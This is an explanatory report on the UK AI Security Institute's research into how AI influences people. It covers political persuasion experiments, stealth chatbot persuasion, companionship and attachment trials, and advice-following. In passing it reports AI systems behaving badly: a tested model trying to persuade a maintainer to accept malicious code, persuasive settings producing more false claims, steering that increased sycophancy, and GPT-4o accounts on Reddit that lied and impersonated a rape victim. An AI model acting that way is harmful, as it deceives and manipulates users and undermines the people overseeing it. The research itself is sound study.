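Both streams continued into 2026 with shorter descriptions, each a single question on the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The human influence question still mentions individual autonomy but no longer includes the claim about delegated decisions. The societal resilience question is about coping with widespread adoption of AI. That adoption is more or less assumed, much as it was in the agenda, which began with the government's hopes for AI and economic growth. A body with that brief can recommend safeguards for a hospital's AI system, but it is less clearly meant to ask whether the hospital should be using one.

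The page also places "manipulating humans" under a separate question about whether AI can act autonomously and evade control. AISI therefore studies manipulation both as something that happens to the public and as a skill a dangerous system might use against its overseers. The page is too brief to replace the May 2025 agenda, and AISI's list of posts up to October 2026 contains no newer agenda, so the 2025 one remains the fullest public account of the two streams.

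The AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant*, an advert for the Human Influence team with a deadline of 1 June 2026, says the team's work is to measure how frontier AI affects its users, "identify risks to human agency and wellbeing" and develop ways to reduce them. The previous year's advert, *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*, closed in September 2025 and described the risks only as "related to Human Influence".

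The two adverts list the same eight topics: persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving, theory of mind, human-like design, sycophancy and emotional relationships with AI. (*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.) AISI changed how it described the purpose of the research but did not add a topic such as jobs or elections. It did not define "human agency", but since the team measures effects on users, the phrase probably means a person's ability to think and choose for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues address the broader question of whether people still have any influence over the institutions around them.

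By December 2026 AISI was introducing the team to the public in terms of security. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the team's question as "what can AI get people to do?" Its opening examples are operatives with links to foreign states who used AI to create false identities and get jobs in Western companies, extremists who used it to recruit, and influence operations in many languages. AISI added an incident from its own testing, in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. All of these cases involve clear wrongdoing by a person or an AI system. Gradual reliance on a well-behaved chatbot would fit poorly with these examples, although the team's job advert leaves room to study that too.

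### Who are the Societal Impacts team?

In June 2026 AISI was also hiring for a team called Societal Impacts. From the advert, *Research Engineer* (deadline 21 June), the team might look like one of the streams under a new name, or like a merger of the two.

Hogarth had already used the name in *Third progress report* (2024) for one of AISI's areas of testing. AISI was also recruiting for a Societal Impacts team around the time it was renamed, in an advert that uses both the institute's old and new names. The risks in that advert, from crime to psychological harm, are nearly identical to those of June 2026.

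Societal Impacts seems to be a parent group that contains both streams. According to the early advert for the Societal Resilience team, its leader was Summerfield, whose title was Societal Impacts Research Director. The sample projects in the June 2026 advert also fit both streams. An engineer might build a game in which several people and AI systems converse, which resembles the human influence experiment in the agenda. Or they might collect and analyse publicly available AI agents, the sort of mapping that societal resilience was set up to do.

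One advert does not fit this explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* describes the Societal Impacts team as studying how AI influences people, using large experiments and randomised controlled trials. This describes Human Influence well but omits the work tracking how AI spreads through the economy. Either the recruiters described only the part of the group that had the vacancy, or AISI has used the name "Societal Impacts" for different things at different times.

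AISI probably did not abolish the Human Influence team in a merger, since it advertised for that team in the same month and was still writing about it in December. There is less evidence about Societal Resilience. AISI applied that label to a publication in March 2026, and in May it announced that a partnership with Microsoft would include societal resilience research. Work on the subject therefore continued, but a separate team may not have been doing it. AISI has not publicly explained how the three names relate, and its adverts and posts are not enough to establish the structure. Even if AISI published a headcount for Societal Impacts, readers could not tell from it how many people work on each stream.

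## How far can AI change people's political views?

AISI's human influence researchers have run some of the largest experiments so far on AI and political opinion. In these experiments, about ten minutes of typed argument with a chatbot moved people's views by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and chatbots persuaded people better than champion debaters did. Nobody has found effects nearly that large in ordinary life, probably because few people debate politics with chatbots. Three American academics had a chatbot quietly argue against its users' views for eight weeks, and those views hardly changed.

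### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. The team came from AISI and several universities, and *Science* published the study in December 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

Participants first rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about one of 707 political issues. They then exchanged messages with a model that argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effect excludes any change that would have happened anyway. The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the model's position.

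Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team says the studies that conflict with its result were smaller.

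The effects also faded, though not completely. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
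| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same *post-training*, which is further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size did not predict persuasiveness well. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found in an experiment that increasing model size made single messages only slightly more persuasive.

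The team tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them measurably more persuasive. The other method used a *reward model*, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o.

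Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to get around the safeguards on commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, but the reward model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need a substitute, and the study does not show how well a cheap one would work.

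To compare instructions, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a 10.6-point effect, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches from research on human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and *deep canvassing*, in which the campaigner listens at length and swaps personal experiences.

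Personalisation never added more than a point, even when a model knew a participant's opening opinion, the reasons for it, and details such as age and party. Simon (2026) observes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people have worried about this kind of targeting since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook data. The small effect of personalisation is reassuring about short conversations with strangers, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant that can draw on months of someone's private messages.

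### Why the most persuasive settings were less accurate

The researchers also used an AI with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Claims were less accurate in the settings that persuaded people best. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model made open models more persuasive but reduced their accuracy by about 2 points. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points. In those settings,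 nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims themselves probably did not change people's minds. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional claim, and inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the number of claims. Telling one large model to make things up also did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more claims becomes less selective about which ones it uses. A model that has to find 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of good ones, although the researchers did not test this directly.

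The models trained to imitate successful conversations became almost 5 points more accurate without becoming less persuasive, so a developer could probably make a persuasive chatbot more truthful.

Using many facts to persuade someone blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation, because a person can inspect a fact, but hardly anyone will inspect 25 of them during a chat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought it had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. Because people are bad at noticing falsehoods, the accuracy of a persuasive chatbot depends mostly on whoever builds and runs it.

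### Debaters, canvassers and donations

That study, which AISI and its university partners first released in June 2026, compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are. It consists of four preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. They gathered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether a person or an AI was trying to persuade them.

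In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after discussing it. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue using information. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. One group of lay persuaders had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

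| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues for everyone, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, they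 went from 6.0 points behind it to 4.1 points behind. No individual in any lay or debating group had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI lost its lead in one version of the experiment, in which the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points.

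So the AI won mainly by saying more, which makes its advantage look less mysterious than "superhuman persuasion" suggests. The advantage might be smaller in a spoken conversation, because listeners can take in words only so fast. The researchers limited speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more. They also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in text, but a real campaigner could close some of the gap by pasting prepared answers.

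In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that Hackenburg and colleagues substantially overstate this result, since giving away pennies may have little to do with real donations. The researchers accept that the stakes were low. The experiment does at least show that people acted on what the AI told them.

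Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people divided a new £1 bonus. A campaign that used AI a week before an election might get most of the benefit, but one that wanted to change people's beliefs permanently would have to keep talking to them.

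### Do chatbots misinform voters?

A chatbot could also distort people's political views without trying to persuade them, by getting facts wrong. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this for AISI with a survey and a series of randomised controlled trials, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

Researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's July 2024 general election. About 32% of those who used chatbots, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. These figures are at the high end of what the survey supports, because the question covered any British political issue, whether or not it affected someone's vote, and only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked where they got political information, compared with 54% who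 named television. But 87% of the people who did ask chatbots about politics called the answers accurate.

In the first trial, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements. Research with either tool made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster. The AI Security Institute concluded that chatbots left people better informed.

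The evidence that chatbots and search are equally good is slightly weaker than the paper's title implies. On the researchers' statistical scale, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between the two tools was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they took the fact that the plausible range covered this whole zone as support for their conclusion. But to show that two tools are equivalent, the range has to fit inside the zone. The trial makes a large difference unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

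Independent studies have found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that Americans who used ChatGPT to read about crime rates and vaccine safety did about as well as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot from California's official voter guide before the state's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than those with an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident.

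In another AISI trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for one side of an issue or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs any more than the ordinary chatbot did. This seems to contradict AISI's persuasion studies, probably because the researchers measured different things. Hackenburg's team recorded whether people moved towards the model's position. Luettgau's team mainly recorded whether people could tell true statements from false ones, and had the persuasive model pick a side at random, so movements in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The result shows that a slanted chatbot did not leave people more misinformed on average, but it does not show that they resisted the slant.

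The trials also used models from 2024 that mostly could not search the web. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so anyone repeating the experiment would struggle to find one without AI.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Hackenburg's team acknowledged in 2025 that people might not put up with long political discussions in everyday life, and called this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

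Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants. For some, the chatbot began to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The rest kept an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

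The quiet campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares the change with the spread of people's answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the quiet campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The quiet campaign's true effect could plausibly have been anything from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

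Lack of opportunity was a large part of the explanation. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the app, which raised the share to 60%, but the chatbot still brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

But the argument also had little effect on the people who received it. Adjusting for those who never did raises the estimate only to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. The chatbot typically used 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that persuasion depends on making many claims, a passing remark should have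 little effect.

Participants were also slightly more likely than others to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this might lose customers. However, people who suspect bias can still be influenced by it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it corrected a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The warning reduced the correction's persuasive effect by only 28%.

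The tenfold difference Velez and colleagues found probably exaggerates the gap between the open conversation and the quiet chatbot a little. They measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while many people with the quiet chatbot had last seen its arguments days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the quiet chatbot's effect was roughly three times its overall figure, though the researchers caution against reading this as cause and effect. The AISI follow-up suggests that the open conversation's effect would also have shrunk over time.

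Persuasion was easier in this experiment because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot could raise the subject only once in a relevant conversation, it had no post-training for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which limited its influence. A determined company might therefore change users' views more, but it would have to make its attempts more obvious.

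A smaller test within the same project is more worrying. In the third week, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a flattering account of it and the other half a balanced one. The flattering version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. This was close to an ordinary persuasion experiment because participants had been asked to raise the topic, but the chatbot only had to slant its answer to a question, not force an argument into an unrelated conversation.

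How often people ask such questions therefore matters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. This is compatible with AISI's finding that a third of chatbot users had asked about politics, since one political question in a month is enough for a person to be counted. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nearly 90% of what people type in political conversations is a request for information or for help with writing or a document. Few people want a debate, but someone who wants information may readily accept a slanted answer.

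### What should we make of the missing effects?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI can out-argue champion debaters, its influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and did not find it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans did badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign propaganda that used its models, in which none of the five operations reached a sizeable real audience.

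Simon attributes this to the difficulty of getting people's attention, since voters can ignore a message that participants in an experiment have agreed to listen to. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning.

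Linch also gives more weight to the weak signs of influence in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability lies between a typical person's and a typical professional's. The guess uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and holding the attention of crowds, so AI could be excellent at typed argument and still mediocre at these other skills.

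The midterms are a poor test of conversational AI, however. Most of the money went on advertisements, and the AISI experiments found that one-way messages persuade people much less than conversations do. A party that expects to lose may also spend more. The chatbot campaign is better evidence, and it supports Simon's point about attention, since few people replied. But 10% to 20% of those who did reply kept talking for an hour or more.

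AI also appears to have changed people's views outside the laboratory at least once. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by GPT-4o seem to have done better than 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Ethical rules prevent most researchers from running such a test, which is one reason Linch suspects that laboratory experiments underestimate what AI can do when dishonest people use it. But everyone who posts on that forum has asked to hear a counterargument, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

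The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main danger may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, even if each message is weak. Velez and colleagues partly agree, noting that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. But people have limited attention, so AI messages may mostly replace other political messages they would have seen anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers need to know how often this happens before they can estimate AI's net effect on society.

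In December 2025 the AI Security Institute said there was little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale. This could be because it rarely happens or because nobody can measure it well. If AI had secretly moved 10% of American voters towards the Republicans, pollsters would probably have noticed something odd, but the error they noticed was in the other direction. They could not distinguish a one-point effect from ordinary polling error, and they would also miss the effects of two campaigns whose chatbots cancelled each other out.

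The experiment by Velez and colleagues is much stronger evidence than the election results because it had a control group and could have detected an effect far smaller than that of an open conversation. It makes a large hidden effect from occasional remarks unlikely. It is weaker evidence about a popular chatbot that leans slightly one way whenever people ask about politics, because if every user gets the same slant, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly put the same questions to chatbots and watch for changes in the answers. These audits would detect the slant but would not measure how many people it had swayed.

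## Do people become attached to AI systems, and does their advice help?

AISI's experiments suggest that people can become mildly attached to a chatbot within a month, and that most say they follow its personal advice. Neither the attachment nor the advice seems to make them happier. In the longest trial, British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Those with a friendly chatbot were sadder to lose it than those with a cold one, even though they found it less engaging as the weeks went by. The trial was too short to show lasting dependence, and it did not focus on the people most at risk.

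### How many people turn to AI for company?

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking how common and how deep relationships with AI become. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rough estimate of how common they are, based on a survey of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

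The question was very broad, so the 33% includes both people who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a bad day and people who spend every evening with an AI partner. The daily figure of 4%, which would be about two million British adults, is a better guide to how many people could be dependent, though many of them may just enjoy using AI this way.

The survey was also the sign-up questionnaire for the four-week trial that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but everyone in it belonged to a website that pays people to take part in online research, and such people probably use AI more than the general population does. On the other hand, AI use has spread since the survey was run in spring 2025.

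Among people who had used AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used companion apps. Rules that covered only companion apps would miss most of this use. Younger people were more likely to seek company from AI, and the odds of doing so were 11 times higher among heavy AI users than among others.

### What happened when Character.AI went down

AISI also studied what people do when they suddenly lose access, using a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters. The forum has about 2.5 million members, who normally write around 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, the rate rose to more than 30 times the average. AISI reports that large numbers of posts during outages described what their writers saw as withdrawal, including anxiety, depression and restlessness. People also wrote that they were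 sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

The surge in posts is itself weak evidence of attachment, because people also complain online when their bank's app stops working. AISI did not publish a comparison with outages of other services, or the share of posts that mentioned withdrawal. Even if a different person wrote every post, a thousand posts an hour would come from about one member in 2,500. The data do not include members who weren't bothered by the outage and didn't post.

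Still, the posts show that some people feel real distress when a companion disappears, and the timing makes the trigger fairly clear. Other research has found similar accounts. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one teenager describes lying in bed and skipping meals while absorbed in stories with Character.AI's bots, and another who had quit felt guilty for abandoning the characters. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after a company updated their companion's personality. These accounts don't show how common such reactions are, or whether the chatbot caused the underlying trouble, since a depressed teenager may spend all day with a chatbot because of the depression.

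### How the researchers made a model friendlier by degrees

To separate cause from effect, Kirk and colleagues had to control how friendly each participant's chatbot was. They could have told a model to be warm or cold, but users can talk it out of such instructions. When the user in a simulated conversation asked for a change of style halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale.

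The researchers instead changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and inspect. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a series of layers. The team looked for another list of numbers, a *steering vector*, that would make the model friendlier when they added it to the activations.

The researchers started with thousands of AI-written pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. In the relationship-seeking replies, the AI might joke, express emotion, claim to have had personal experiences or show a personal interest in the user. The researchers then trained the steering vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

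The method multiplies a steering vector by a number, λ, and adds the result to the activations at the model's 31st layer. At λ = +1 the model is very eager to be friends, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is formal and distant. When simulated users asked the steered model for a different personality, it shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A separate experiment with 297 participants confirmed that people noticed its friendliness rising in roughly even steps as λ increased, and that the model still made sense.

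However, the dial changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of settings. Some of the effects could therefore come from flattery.

### The four-week trial

The main trial ran in spring 2025. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 began the conversations and 1,820 completed the final session. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

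The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones.

| Participants' ratings, from 0 to 100 | Friendly models' lead |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 points |
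| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points |

All of these differences except the one in helpfulness were too large to explain by chance, but they were modest. Most participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. People with friendly models also became 4.9 points more likely to believe that AI is conscious, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

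People liked the +0.5 friendliness setting most and became most attached to it, while +1 put some of them off. Commercial chatbots may be approaching +0.5. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier, with the typical 2025 model equivalent to about +0.3 on their scale.

The subject of conversation affected reliance, one of the outcomes most relevant to human agency, more than the AI's friendliness did. Reliance here meant wishing to consult the AI between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. People could therefore still come to rely on a chatbot for their private problems even if a company made it less friendly.

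Memory, by contrast, made little difference to attachment, although participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them.

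### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it. A gambler may enjoy a slot machine less and less but feel just as strong an urge to play. Kirk and colleagues think they saw a mild version of this pattern among their participants.

In the first session, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to four points, because people had become less interested in the friendly models and had come to like the cold ones more. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier models.

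Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose slightly faster with friendlier models, though this difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers were concerned because participants became more attached while feeling less understood. In a healthy friendship the novelty also wears off, but friends understand each other better as they grow closer.

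But their evidence that wanting grew is weaker than their evidence that enjoyment fell. They measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The rise could reflect growing dependence or just ordinary regret that something is ending. Participants also couldn't seek more AI companionship during the trial, because the researchers had fixed the number of sessions. They only said they were more likely to seek it in future, although Gausen (2025), a researcher at AISI, told an audience in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that people sought more of it even as they enjoyed it less.

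Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how their own ratings of liking and wanting the AI changed. About 45% came to like and want it more, 18% liked and wanted it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

The researchers sorted people by the direction of the changes, so someone whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment dipped slightly would count. The 23% figure therefore doesn't mean that 23% of people were becoming addicted. The pattern was also common among people with cold models. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a friendly model instead of a cold one. Their figures imply that about 25% of people with friendly models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. The gap was wider between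 people who discussed personal matters with a friendly model and those who discussed politics with a cold one, at one extra case for every 11 people.

### The farewell test

People may not describe their feelings accurately, so the researchers also observed their behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

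After a month of conversations, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the AI. Among those who had talked to it only once, about 28% did, judging by the odds ratio in the paper. Some people evidently said goodbye out of politeness after one chat, but familiarity seems to have made goodbyes more common. Those who said goodbye scored about 66 out of 100 for sadness, compared with 36 for those who left immediately.

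The comparison between a month and a single session is less reliable than the rest of the trial, because the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The farewells only partly support the idea that friendly models cause attachment. People were most likely to say goodbye to the moderately friendly model, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so on average the friendly and cold settings did not clearly differ. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, perhaps because the coldest model replied brusquely.

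### Did anyone feel better?

A friendly chatbot put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the trial, and friendly models had no measurable effect on any of these. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect in either direction.

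People who had spent the month discussing their personal lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had used the AI once, the political group seemed to have improved and the personal group seemed to have stayed the same. They therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better. Their explanation again relies on comparing groups they did not randomise.

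The trial shows that warmth added nothing to people's wellbeing. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a lonely person is better off with a chatbot than with nobody to talk to.

### Do people follow personal advice from AI?

A chatbot can affect people who aren't attached to it if they act on its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this for AISI with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they felt.

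Among those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who also received advice because the chatbot tends to offer suggestions even about gardening or football. The personal conversations therefore raised the figure by about 16 points. Much of the other 59.5% may reflect how willing people are to try a harmless suggestion, or to tell a researcher that they did.

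People followed advice on health most often (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%), though only the difference between health and careers was clear. These rates do not average to 75.6%, probably because the researchers calculated them for a different set of participants, grouped by what each conversation was actually about. People may have followed career advice least often because changing jobs is usually harder than, for example, going to bed earlier.

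The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to be more cautious or more practical did not reliably change how many people followed its advice. Giving it personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the only details the chatbot had were questionnaire answers.

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people did not seem to become more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when an AI grader rated its possible consequences as serious, and 62% did so when they described their problem as very severe. However, the researchers did not recruit people who were ill or in crisis, and most of the problems people raised were fairly minor. The results also do not show that people followed the riskiest part of the advice. Someone whose chatbot suggested both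 a daily walk and a new career could have taken only the walk and still correctly reported following the advice.

### Was the advice any good?

Only about 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. The researchers used an automatic filter to catch harmful replies before participants saw them, then checked the flagged ones by hand. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Ordinary chatbots may not have such a filter, and at the same rate, hundreds of millions of users would receive many bad replies.

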